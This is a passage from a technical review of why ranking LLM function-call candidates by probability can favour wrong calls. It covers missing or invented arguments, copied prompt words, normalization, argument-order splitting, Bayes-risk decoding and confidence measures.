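### Can a perfectly trained model have a bad mode?

Most earlier work treated these failures as errors of the model. Yoshida and colleagues argue that a model can have a bad mode without making any error, if its training data contains a little noise of a repetitive kind. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely good outputs for a prompt, and that a share $\epsilon$ of the training examples has one of $M$ equally likely bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model gives each good output a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\epsilon/M$. The bad outputs come out on top when

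$$\epsilon > \frac{1}{1 + N/M}$$

For a simple sentence with 20 valid translations and 10 possible bad outputs, noise must stay below 1/3. If a scientific abstract can be written in $2^{100}$ ways and there are still 10 bad outputs, the limit falls to about $8 \times 10^{-30}$, so even one bad example in a trillion is far too many. At that noise level, sampling from the same model would return a bad abstract only once in a trillion attempts.

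An API call has far fewer valid forms than an abstract. If there is one correct string and one truncated version, the truncated version becomes the most likely string only if it appears in more than half of the training examples. If the call has three arguments that can come in any order, there are six correct strings, and if these are equally common, the threshold falls to 1/7, or about 14%. A required argument is unlikely to be missing that often, since a call without it would fail. This is more plausible for an optional argument, which the people who wrote the training examples might often have left out. A long free-text argument, such as the body of an email, would lower the threshold much further.

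So noise in the data is a weaker explanation for calls than for abstracts. The formula still applies because it also describes the choice between the bracket and the comma. For that choice, the short call is the single bad output ($M = 1$), and $N$ is $1/q$, or 1.67, which gives the same limit of 0.374 as before. Here $N$ measures how widely the model spreads its probability after the comma, whether or not the alternatives are correct. A call with only one correct form can therefore still rank below a truncated one if the model splits its probability among several possible next arguments or values.

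### Tasks with few correct outputs

Several experiments suggest that the problem is milder when there are few correct outputs. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, using the same type of model for both. Translations got much worse with very wide beams. Corrections stopped improving at a width of about 10 but did not get worse, and beyond that width beam search always found the mode. The model gave its best correction a probability of 40% on average, so a short competitor was unlikely to outrank it.

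*Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) took this further with word inflection, such as producing the genitive plural of the German *Bruder*, where there is nearly always one right answer. Across 90 languages, the empty string was never the most probable output of their Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An older type of model did fail when data was scarce. For Zarma, which had only 56 training examples, its most probable output was empty for 81.25% of the test words.

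These tasks differ in more than the number of right answers, so Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, varied only the amount of information in the input. They trained translation models on source sentences cut to between 0% and 100% of their length, and kept the full target sentences. The less of the source a model received, the more wide beams shortened its output. Random samples from the same models had nearly the right length.

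Yoshida and colleagues saw the same pattern in LLaMA-7B. When its mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) adds that when an instruction-trained model's mode is not empty, it is usually high-quality.

Calls resemble grammar correction more than translation, so an empty call should be rare. A missing argument can occur much more easily, because the short call only has to score higher than the full one at the comma where the argument would begin. Alpaca's errors suggest that having few correct forms is not enough to prevent omissions, since 43% of its wrong first-ranked calls lacked an argument. Some of those omissions may be unrelated to length, for instance if the model missed something the user said. The amount of training may also matter, since the grammar and inflection models each learned one task from many examples,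 while Alpaca had two examples in its prompt.

Better training can stop a model from giving an empty output the highest probability without fixing the order of the list. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) examined translation models trained without label smoothing, a technique that makes a model less certain, or with additional machine-made translations. Both changes sharply reduced how often the most probable translation was empty, in one case almost to zero. Yet among the most probable translations, the models' rankings matched quality little better than chance.

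## Why a wrong value can outrank the permitted one

The second and third candidates in the restaurant search differ only in cuisine, so a missing argument cannot explain why the forbidden "Burgers" ranked above the permitted "American".

### Words that already appear in the prompt

Wang and colleagues conjectured that "Burgers" was probable because the user had mentioned it, but they did not test this. One test would be to reword the request and score both calls again.

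Later research on copying makes the conjecture more plausible. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) placed a short text before a factual question and measured how the next-token probabilities changed. For example, before "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", they put a sentence about white bananas, a sentence about Ottawa, or just the random word "Promotion". Each time, the word from the added text became more probable. Such words usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. This effect, which they call contextual entrainment, appeared in all five models they tested. They traced it to between 3 and 10% of the attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Switching these heads off mostly removed the effect.

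Larger models can be less prone to copying a false statement but more prone to copying a random word. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. In the Cerebras-GPT family, a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raised the wrong answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model (111 million parameters) and by 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). For a random word, the increase was 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest.

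*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found the same tendency for whole sentences in 26 models. A false statement about the question's subject cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 22.4%. Accuracy fell less in the version trained to follow instructions, from 79.2% to 55.3%.

These experiments only partly fit the restaurant search. The documentation in the prompt listed "American", so copying should have made that word more probable too. Also, in the published part of the conversation, the user asks for a "burger joint", but the model wrote "Burgers", which is probably a different token from "burger". Copying could explain the ranking only if the user's wording influenced the model more than the list of permitted values did. Niu and colleagues found that the strength of the effect depends on meaning, but they did not compare a user's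 words with a list of options.

Copying is also often correct. The city in the restaurant call, "Mountain View", comes from the conversation. *Measuring and Mitigating Constraint Violations...* (Wang, Jean and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the same word can be copied correctly or incorrectly. A user asks to see "wrecks to avoid on the interstate". The correct call is to a function named `GET_INFO_TRAFFIC`, with "wrecks" as the obstruction to avoid. GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, instead called `GET_INFO_WRECKS`, which does not exist. It put "wrecks" in the function name, apparently because many function names in its prompt began with `GET_INFO_`. In these tests, violations of the rules on functions and arguments ranged from 3% to 14.8%, compared with about 0.6% for syntax errors.

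### No later token can take the probability back

Suppose the model gives "Burgers" a probability of 0.5 and "American" 0.3 (illustrative numbers). In both cases, the rest of the call (the closing quotation mark, the city and the bracket) has a combined probability of 0.9. The two finished calls then have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.27, the same 5 to 3 ratio as the probabilities of the two values.

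One might expect the model to penalize the first call once it contains a forbidden value. It can't, because the probabilities of the next token must sum to 1 after "Burgers" just as they do after "American". If $v$ is the value and $z$ runs over all the ways to finish the call, then

$$\sum_z p(v, z \mid x) = p(v \mid x)\sum_z p(z \mid x, v) = p(v \mid x)$$

All the calls with "Burgers" therefore have a total probability of 0.5, whatever follows that value. The call with "American" can rank first only if each of them has a probability below 0.27, which means the most likely way to finish after "Burgers" must have a probability below 0.54. But the punctuation and the city are about as predictable after a forbidden value as after a permitted one.

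Local normalization, which makes the probabilities sum to 1 at every step, causes label bias, a preference for tokens with few likely continuations. This bias also favored calls with a missing argument. Among values, it favors one with a single likely ending over one with several. If the model were unsure whether to write "American" or "American food", the correct call would fall even further behind the one with "Burgers".

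*A Globally Normalized Neural Model for Semantic Parsing* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar effect in code. A step that produces a variable name divides its probability among many possible names, so the model tends to assign higher probability to programs without such steps. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) argues that label bias also affects language models that have no separate input.

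This explanation has an important limit. *Global Normalization for Streaming Speech Recognition in a Modular Framework* (2022) points out that if a model has the whole input before it starts writing, normalizing at each step does not restrict which probabilities it can give to complete outputs. The restriction matters in live speech recognition, where a later sound may show that an earlier word was wrong. An API prompt lists the permitted cuisines before the model writes anything, so a better model could give "Burgers" almost no probability when it writes the value. The error in the restaurant search therefore starts at the value, and local normalization only prevents later tokens from correcting it.

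### Scoring whole outputs against one another

Global normalization removes the requirement that each step sum to 1. The model gives every step a positive score $s$, multiplies the scores, and divides by the total for all possible outputs:

$$p_G(y \mid x) = \frac{\prod_t s(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)}{\sum_{y'} \prod_t s(y'_t \mid y'_{<t}, x)}$$

A low score at a late step can now reduce the probability of the steps before it. Suppose "Burgers" and "American" keep their scores of 0.5 and 0.3, and the closing quotation mark scores 0.2 after "Burgers" and 1 after "American". The products are 0.10 and 0.30. If these were the only possible outputs, their probabilities would be 0.25 and 0.75, and the permitted value, "American", would rank first. If nothing else could follow "Burgers", a locally normalized model would have to scale the 0.2 back up to 1.

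The difficulty is the denominator, which covers far too many outputs to compute. Huang and colleagues avoided it when they built a globally normalized model for semantic parsing, the task of turning a request into code. They started with TranX, a parser that writes a program as a series of grammar rules, and first trained it in the ordinary way. They then ran beam search with a width of 20 on the training examples and used the wrong programs in the beam as competitors. The training loss for each pair was

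$$\max\{0,\; o(\text{wrong}) - o(\text{correct}) + 0.1\}$$

where $o$ is the average logit over the steps of the program. The loss is zero only when the correct program leads by at least 0.1, so the training directly compares finished outputs.

| Dataset | Output | Training examples | Measure | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | Logical forms | 4,473 | Exact match | 75.63% | 76.32% |
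| CoNaLa | Python | 2,379 | Overlap with reference code | 25.84 | 27.08 |
| Spider | SQL | 8,695 | Exact match | 73.79% | 73.69% |

The gains were modest on the two smaller datasets, and there was no gain on Spider. Huang and colleagues suspect that the Spider parser, the only one built on a pretrained language model, had already learned its step-by-step probabilities well enough to avoid most label bias. But Spider also had the most training data, so we can't tell from this experiment whether pretraining or the amount of data was responsible. On CoNaLa, keeping the local model and reordering its beam with extra trained scorers worked better than global normalization, scoring 28.39.

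In an earlier study, *An Empirical Investigation of Beam-Aware Training in Supertagging*, Negrinho, Gormley and Gordon (2020) also found that stronger models gain less from this kind of training. They trained models on the contents of their own beams to give each word in a sentence one of about 1,000 grammatical categories. At a beam width of 8, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.4% for a model that read the whole sentence first. A simpler model that saw only the current word and the categories already assigned gained much more.

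*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* reports that global normalization later brought significant improvements in live speech recognition. For structured outputs, the most similar recent method is the rank-based reward that Lee and colleagues used for polynomials in 2025. It also trains on whole outputs from the beam, but it leaves the model locally normalized.

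### Copied, misjudged and invented values

A value can be wrong in three ways, and a schema check would catch only the first. In the fictional weather service, if the user asks for a forecast in kelvin and the model writes "kelvin", it has copied a value that the schema does not permit. If the user asks for fahrenheit and the model writes "celsius", the value is permitted but wrong. If the user mentions no day and the model writes "tomorrow", the model has made the value up.

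Recent studies measure all three, but they mostly examine one call per prompt, so they don't show whether the correct value ranked second or fifth. Yu and colleagues also note that no earlier dataset scored each field of a call separately and graded the examples by difficulty.

**Copied but not permitted.** The most direct evidence comes from *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on calls to live commercial services. In a search for people, the description of the `department` argument gave only one example, "executive", although the service accepted at least 18 terms. Tasks asked for human resources staff or engineers, for example, but the service accepted `hr`, not `human_resources`, and had no term `engineering`. All 88 scored calls used a term the service did not accept, and it returned zero results without reporting an error.

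When the researchers listed the permitted values in the schema, the failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. Across all the arguments they tested this way, only 3 of 395 calls contained a value outside the list. So current models rarely make Alpaca's mistake of ignoring a list in the prompt, but they still guess when there is no list. Many services provide no list. Only 7.5% of 721,320 arguments in public API documents had a declared list, though many of the others, such as names, do not need one. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company whose gateway carried the calls.

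**Permitted but wrong.** An incomplete list of values can cause a different error. One service described a car's condition as "used or new" but also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models wrote `used` in all 23 calls, and the service returned 21 plausible cars that didn't match the request. Adding the missing value to the schema eliminated the error. *BioTool* (2026) describes a similar error where no documentation was missing. A model searching biological sequences chose `blastp` instead of `tblastn`. Both are valid, but `blastp` compares proteins with proteins, while `tblastn` compares proteins with translated DNA.

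These errors probably make up most of the failures in strong models, since Yu and colleagues found that such models' failed calls rarely break the schema. In *Agent Seer* (2026), which tests calls in automatically generated scenarios, an inaccurate value was the main fault in 223 of 360 records with a faulty argument. The names and types were usually right. The mix can be very different in smaller models. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) attributes 51.5% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's argument errors to incorrect arguments, but only 17.2% of those made by Hammer2.1-7B, which more often left arguments out.

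Papers differ on what counts as an invented value. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts any value that the user never provided, explicitly or implicitly, even if it is a sensible guess that turns out to be correct. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, accepts a value from a fixed list if its meaning clearly fits what the user asked for, so "American" is a reasonable inference for a burger joint. *EVA-Bench* rates an invented value as more serious when the call changes a record than when it only looks something up.

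How often a model fills in arguments it cannot know depends heavily on the model. Li, Guo and colleagues gave models a function with 20 arguments, including some whose values they could not know, such as a code for the next page of results. Two models filled in such an argument in every call, and five never did. One model put an asterisk in every field, as if it were a wildcard, although the documentation didn't mention one. The tasks needed three arguments, but the average call had 5.4.

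Local normalization contributes to some invented values. Once the model has written the start of a required argument, such as `city="`, the probabilities of the possible next tokens must sum to 1, even if the user has not named a city. Every finished call from that point will contain a made-up city or an empty value. The model can avoid this only by asking the user before it starts the call.

A value can also be missing because an earlier call should have supplied it but didn't. In the multi-step tasks of *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), between 66.8% and 81.3% of failures involved a value that no earlier call or input had supplied. In most of the other failures, the model used a supplied value incorrectly.

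Examples and reasoning can make invented content rare on narrow tasks. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested ten small models on turning 716 requests into settings for running software services. The best setups produced an unsupported value or requirement in about 1% of responses. In one failure, a user asked only for a limit on processor use, and the model added a location for the service. In another, the model chose the right machine but reported its storage use, 18%, as its memory use.

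### When two readings are right

In all these cases there was a better value to find, but *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity* (Jiang, Mitsopoulou et al., 2026) studies questions with more than one correct answer. For example, "Show German books" can mean books by German authors or books from German publishers. The queries for these two meanings diverge at the step where the model names the table to join, and one table name usually gets nearly all the probability.

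Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives `author` a probability of 0.98 and `publisher` 0.01. If it later adds a semicolon to the author query with a probability of 0.05, that variant has a probability of 0.049 before the remaining steps, almost five times that of the publisher query. Equivalent author queries that differ only in formatting or table order can fill the beam in this way and push out the publisher query.

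The proposed remedy raises the logits of table and column names that are close in meaning to the model's first choice. Before decoding, an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers, measures how similar the names in the database are. While the model writes a name, the method blocks continuations that match nothing in the database. It then changes the logit $z_d$ of each remaining alternative $d$ to

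$$z'_d = z_d + \alpha\,(z_q - z_{q'})\,\mathrm{sim}(q, d)$$

Here $q$ is the most probable continuation, $q'$ is the second most probable, and the similarity lies between 0 and 1. The strength $\alpha$ is below 1, so no alternative can rank above $q$ at that step.

For example, suppose the logits are 10 for `author`, 6 for `price` and 5 for `publisher`, and the similarity to `author` is 0.1 for `price` and 0.9 for `publisher` (these numbers are illustrative). With $\alpha = 0.8$, the logit of `price` rises to 6.32 and that of `publisher` to 7.88. The publisher reading moves into second place, and its probability rises from 0.7% to 12% of the author reading's probability.

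SchemaBeam combines this adjustment with beam search and removes duplicate queries. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 2,948 questions from AmbiQT, where the ambiguity concerns a column, a join or a table, and on 373 vague questions from Ambrosia. The table shows the percentage of questions for which both correct readings appeared in the first five queries, with ordinary beam search and with SchemaBeam.

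| Model | Column | Join | Table | Vague question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 → 38.4 | 16.6 → 54.8 | 17.2 → 39.0 | 8.9 → 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 16.4 → 44.5 | 40.3 → 76.6 | 23.8 → 54.5 | 6.3 → 19.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 32.4 → 47.4 | 58.6 → 81.7 | 29.5 → 53.1 | 13.8 → 25.8 |

Ordinary beam search found both readings for more than half of the join questions with the largest model, so Jiang and colleagues' claim that it "will never reach" the second reading in a case like the German books is too strong as a general rule. SchemaBeam still improves coverage substantially for every model and takes only about 10% longer. For Llama's column questions, blocking nonexistent names raised coverage from 10.6% to 17.9%, and the similarity adjustment accounted for most of the remaining gain.

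The method did much less to raise the chance of finding at least one correct reading. For Qwen3.6 27B, that chance rose from 70.6% to 71.2% on column questions and fell from 77.6% to 75.4% on table questions.

An API call usually has only one correct value, so a wider choice of candidates helps only if another method then selects the correct one. SchemaBeam's adjustment keeps the most probable name in first place at each step, even if that name is wrong. It can also promote names that do not belong in the query. For one question that required counting rows, ordinary beam search succeeded, but SchemaBeam ranked the correct query too low because the adjustment had also raised the probability of other columns.

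## How one correct call is split across many strings

The question about German books had two correct meanings. More often, a request has one correct meaning but many correct strings, and beam search ranks each string separately. A call with $n$ named arguments can be written in $n!$ orders: 6 for three arguments, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. SQL queries vary in the same way. *SQLNet* (Xu, Liu and Song, 2017) gives the example of a query with the conditions `score='1-0' AND goal=16`, which returns the same result if the two are swapped.

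Punctuation adds variants too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong response from Qwen2.5-7B for which all the extra samples had the same meaning as the first and differed only in their quotation marks.

### Fourth place for the model's favorite call

Suppose that in the restaurant search the model gives a total probability of 0.60 to the correct call, which has a city, a cuisine and a price range. A call without the price range gets 0.25, a call with only the city gets 0.11, and other calls share the remaining 0.04 (all illustrative). If the model spreads each total evenly over the possible orders, the candidate list looks like this:

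| Rank | Arguments | Probability of each string |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | City and cuisine, in either order | 0.125 |
| 3 | City | 0.11 |
| 4–9 | City, cuisine and price range, in any of six orders | 0.10 |

The correct call ranks fourth at best, although the model assigns it more probability than all other calls combined. Greedy decoding also gets the call wrong, because it omits the price range. Leaving aside the 0.04, the most probable first argument is the city (0.435), and the most probable second argument is the cuisine (0.225). Of that 0.225, 0.125 goes to the call that ends there and only 0.10 to the one that continues with the price range.

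The Optimization Verification test would report a scoring error here. But the model needs no further training to get this request right, since the correct call already has the highest total probability when the probabilities of all the strings that express it are added together.

An even split is the extreme case. Real models give some orders more probability than others. If the most likely order took half of the correct call's probability, and the most likely order of the two-argument call took 80% of that call's, the best strings would have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, and the correct call would rank first. *Order Matters* (2015) describes a model that learned to write five words, each labeled with its position, with no required order. Of the 120 possible orders, it settled on first to last, last to first, and small variations of these.

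Alpaca's list in the real restaurant search also suggests a strong preference for particular argument orders. Its first three candidates each had two arguments. If probability had been split evenly between orders, each candidate would have tied with its reversed version, but no reversed version appeared in the top five. The correct call may still have lost some probability to its other five orders.

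### Adding up equivalent strings

Choosing the most probable string is the best rule only if exactly one string counts as right. If several do, the quantity to compare is the total for each group $G$ of equivalent strings:

$$P(G \mid x) = \sum_{y \in G} p(y \mid x)$$

For API calls, a program can parse each candidate, sort its arguments by name and add up the probabilities of candidates that then match. Ye and colleagues group sampled calls this way to estimate a model's confidence. In the example, the totals are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.11, and the correct call comes first.

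However, a candidate list can leave out part of a call's total probability. Among the four most probable strings, the two-argument call has its full 0.25, but the correct call has only one of its six orders, or 0.10. A fifth string raises the correct call to 0.20, and it takes the lead only when a sixth raises it to 0.30. A short list can therefore keep the wrong call in front even after the program merges duplicates.

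*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound that can be adapted to show when a list is long enough. If the leading group's lead is larger than the total probability outside the list, the missing strings cannot change the winner. With six strings, the lead is 0.05 and the probability outside the list is 0.34, so the result could still change. With eight, the lead is 0.25 and only 0.14 is outside, so the correct call is certain to win.

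When a call has few arguments, the developer can avoid the partial sum by writing out every order and having the model score each one. This takes six scoring runs for three arguments but 120 for five. The developer can also sample at random. About 60 of 100 samples would be the correct call in some order, so counting them estimates the call's total probability. SQL queries have too many equivalent forms to list, so text-to-SQL systems often run the sampled queries and group them by result.

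### Minimizing expected loss

Grouping treats every wrong call as equally bad. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) describes as a remedy for relying on probability alone, is more general. It chooses the output with the lowest expected loss, where $L(h, r)$ is the cost of returning $h$ when the right output is $r$:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h} \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, L(h, r)$$

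The table applies three losses to the example. The first is 1 unless the strings are identical, and the second is 1 unless the calls have the same meaning. The third adds 1 for each missing argument and 2 for each unrequested one. It leaves out the 0.04 that belongs to other calls.

| Call | Strings must match | Meanings must match | Missing 1, unrequested 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, cuisine, price range | 0.90 | **0.40** | 0.94 |
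| City, cuisine | **0.875** | 0.75 | **0.82** |
| City | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.45 |

The first loss gives the same ranking as string probability, and the second gives the same ranking as group totals. Under the third, the two-argument call ranks first even though the model assigns a higher probability to the user wanting a price range. This can be reasonable, because an unrequested price filter hides restaurants, while a missing one only returns too many. If both kinds of mistake have a loss of 1, the full call ranks first again, with an expected loss of 0.47 against 0.71.

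*Query and Conquer* (2025) shows that majority voting is the special case in which an output earns 1 for an exact match with a sample and 0 otherwise. For SQL, it compares the queries' results instead of requiring an exact match.

The best call may not be in the candidate list. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) computes the risk over structures, such as sets, instead of strings, and many of these structures have a formula that gives the best answer directly. For a call in which missing and unrequested arguments are penalized equally, the rule is to include every argument that is more likely than not to belong there. Suppose a list has three equally probable candidates, one with city and cuisine, one with city and price range, and one with cuisine and price range. Each argument appears in two of the three candidates, so the rule returns a call with all three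 arguments, which is not in the list. A developer would have to check that the arguments can be used together.

All these methods depend on the model's own probabilities. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) explains that the expectation should be taken over the outputs people would write, but nobody knows that distribution, so minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the model's instead. If the model favors "Burgers" over "American", adding up the probabilities of each call's different orderings still leaves "Burgers" ahead.

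### Surface form competition

Different wordings of a value can split its probability too. Holtzman, West and colleagues studied this in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) with multiple-choice questions, where a model usually picks the option it gives the highest probability. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but "Bathtub", which is not an option, takes much of the probability. A wrong option such as "Puddle" can then score higher than the right one.

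Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic text:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For a question that begins "The bar closed because", the generic text is just "because". A rare phrase is improbable after both the question and the generic text, so its rarity largely cancels out of the corrected score. Holtzman and colleagues tested eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on 16 sets of questions. The corrected score was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another science set.

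To test whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed questions about cause and effect. The model scored the same ending, "the bar closed", after "it was crowded" and after "it was 3 AM", instead of comparing those two phrases as endings. With only one string to score, different wordings could not compete. The researchers conclude that competition was the main reason plain probability had done worse than the corrected score, but the evidence is mixed. Plain probability did better on the reversed questions than on the originals with four of the eight models, equally well with one and worse with three, including the largest (83.6%, down from 85.2%). The reversed sentences also sound less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

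The experiments did not include API calls. A developer could try the correction on them by using the API documentation, without the user's request, as the generic text. This would lower the rank of calls that are common whatever the user wants, such as one with only a city, but it could also promote rare mistakes. In an illustrative case, a correct string has a probability of 0.10 with the request and 0.02 without it, so its score is 5. A call with an odd extra argument has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, so it scores 10 and ranks above the correct one.

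Wiegreffe and colleagues questioned whether competition explains much of the lost accuracy. They measured the total probability that six models gave to the listed options. This total was close to 100% for every model when the prompt included one worked example and showed the options as a lettered list, leaving almost no probability for other wordings. But accuracy did not always rise with the total. OPT 30B and the smaller of two GPT-3 base models were most accurate with the prompts that put the least probability on the options. For FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, both trained to follow instructions, accuracy and total probability rose together.

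They also separated the effects of the prompt's two parts on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Showing the options without the question raised the options' total probability by 67 percentage points and accuracy by about 6. Adding the question raised the total by only about 3 more points but accuracy by about 12. So the options mostly showed the models which strings were allowed, and the question helped them choose among them. Holtzman and colleagues' correction generally lowered the accuracy of FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, the strongest models in the test.

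A schema that lists the permitted values probably works in a similar way. It shows the model which terms the service accepts, but not which one the user meant. Strings that put the arguments in different orders also still compete with each other.

### Does a fixed order solve the problem?

In principle, a fixed order removes this competition. Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models*, note that if two labels always appear in the same order in the training data, the model gives the reverse order a probability of about 0. In the restaurant example, each of the three calls would then be a single string, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.11, and the correct one would rank first. Different wordings of a free-text value, such as "NYC" and "New York City", could still compete.

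Nobody appears to have measured how far a fixed order achieves this for API calls. The closest experiments measure accuracy on other tasks with unordered outputs. In *QASem Parsing* (2022), Klein, Hirsch and colleagues trained T5-small, a small language model, to write a set of question-answer pairs about a verb or noun in a sentence, such as who did something and when. They varied the order of the pairs in the training data. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missing and wrong pairs.

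| Order in training | Verbs, all data | Verbs, small sample | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.4 | 48.1 | 40.1 |
| By question word | 58.4 | 48.2 | 41.4 |
| By position of the answer | 57.6 | 48.8 | 41.1 |
| Many orders of each set | 51.6 | 50.0 | 40.8 |

With plenty of data, training on a fixed order scored three to four points higher than training on a random one, and training on many orders of each set did worst. On the small sample, training on many orders did best. The benefit of a fixed order therefore depends on the task and the amount of data. These scores do not measure how the model divided its probability among the orders.

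The choice of order also matters. Madaan and colleagues put specific labels before general ones, because a specific label makes the general one easy to predict. Reversing that order lowered F1 by 12% on average. When the 24 examples in GPT-3's prompt listed specific labels first instead of using a random order, its score rose from 34 to 39.5 on naming types of entities and from 14.5 to 16.5 on naming emotions.

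Their method also makes the model write the number of labels before the labels, which contributed more than the order did. On entity types, BART scored 53.5 with both changes, 50.5 without the chosen order and 48.0 without the number. Writing the number first would also help greedy decoding in the restaurant example, because the model would write "3", with a probability of 0.60, and then choose among the six correct strings. It would not help beam search, which would still compare complete strings with probabilities of 0.125 and 0.10.

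Early text-to-SQL systems tried to make training insensitive to order. *Seq2SQL* (2017) used reinforcement learning to reward any query that returned the right result, whatever the order of its conditions, but Xu and colleagues note that this improved accuracy by only 2%. Instead of writing the conditions as a sequence, their own system, SQLNet, computes a separate probability for each column, predicts how many columns the query needs and selects that many of the most probable ones. It returned the right result for 68.3% of questions, 8.9 points more than Seq2SQL. About 3 of those points came from a new way of matching columns to words in the question, so the change in how order is handled does not explain the whole gain.

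## How well probability predicts correctness

Even if each call had only one possible string, ranking by probability would work only if correct calls tended to be more probable than wrong ones. Researchers check this in two ways, which can give opposite results. Some compare outputs for different prompts, to see whether a model gives higher probabilities on the prompts it gets right. Others compare several outputs for the same prompt. Only the second method tests how well probability ranks a candidate list, because all the candidates in a list come from the same prompt.

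The table shows four requests to an assistant, with the probabilities of the two best candidates for each (illustrative numbers).

| Request | Most probable call | Next call |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, correct | 0.05, wrong |
| B | 0.80, correct | 0.10, wrong |
| C | 0.30, wrong | 0.25, correct |
| D | 0.20, wrong | 0.15, correct |

Across requests, every first call with a probability above 0.5 is correct and every one below 0.5 is wrong, so a developer could run the calls for A and B and ask the user to clarify C and D. Within a request, the more probable call is correct only half the time, which is no better than chance. Top-1 accuracy is therefore 50%, although in-list accuracy is 100%.

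### Confidence in function calls

Ye and colleagues measured how well a model's confidence separates correct from wrong function calls across prompts. They took 1,000 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark made up mostly of Python functions. Some requests offer the model one function, others offer several, and some need more than one call. Eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters answered each request once by greedy decoding and ten more times by sampling. The researchers left out greedy answers that a program could not parse, about 3.4% of the total.

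The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Confidence score | Source | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Total log probability | Greedy answer | 0.76 |
| Total log probability, meaningful tokens only | Greedy answer | 0.78 |
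| Log probability of the least likely token | Greedy answer | 0.72 |
| Average log probability per token | Greedy answer | 0.71 |
| Number of tokens | Greedy answer | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy, grouping identical strings | Ten samples | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, grouping by syntax tree | Ten samples | 0.74 |
| Predictive entropy, no grouping | Ten samples | 0.68 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | Greedy answer and ten samples | 0.68 |

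Total log probability, the same quantity that orders a plain beam, predicted correctness better than any other standard score. Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. Grouping function calls by syntax tree, which ignores argument order, improved semantic entropy slightly on nearly all of the ten test sets, but the gain was statistically significant on only one. With a higher sampling temperature or 30 samples, semantic entropy roughly matched total log probability on requests that the available functions could answer, but it took many times the computation.

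Meaningful tokens are those where a different choice could change whether the call is correct. They include function and argument names, values, and the punctuation that adds an argument or ends the call. An equals sign after an argument name does not count, because the format requires it. Restricting the score to these tokens did not significantly improve AUROC, but it reduced a measure of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.147 to 0.091. Calls had been correct more often than their full string probabilities implied, as would happen if one call's probability were split across several spellings.

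Average log-probability per token, which vLLM uses by default to rank a beam, predicted correctness about as well as the total on requests of a single type. It did worse on the mixture, which contains both short answers and long ones with several calls. A long answer has more chances for a mistake, and the total reflects this while the average does not.

An AUROC of 0.78 is useful in practice. The models were right 79% of the time on requests that offered several functions and needed several calls. Refusing to run the 30% of answers that scored lowest on meaningful tokens raised accuracy on the rest to 86%.

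The samples added little because the models' outputs hardly varied. The average token in a function call had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to general-knowledge questions, and the uncertainty was usually limited to fewer than five tokens. In one wrong response, Qwen2.5-7B added `year=1882`, an argument the function doesn't have, to a request for the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss*. The samples for that response differed only in quotation marks and all repeated the mistake, so reordering them could not have produced a correct call.

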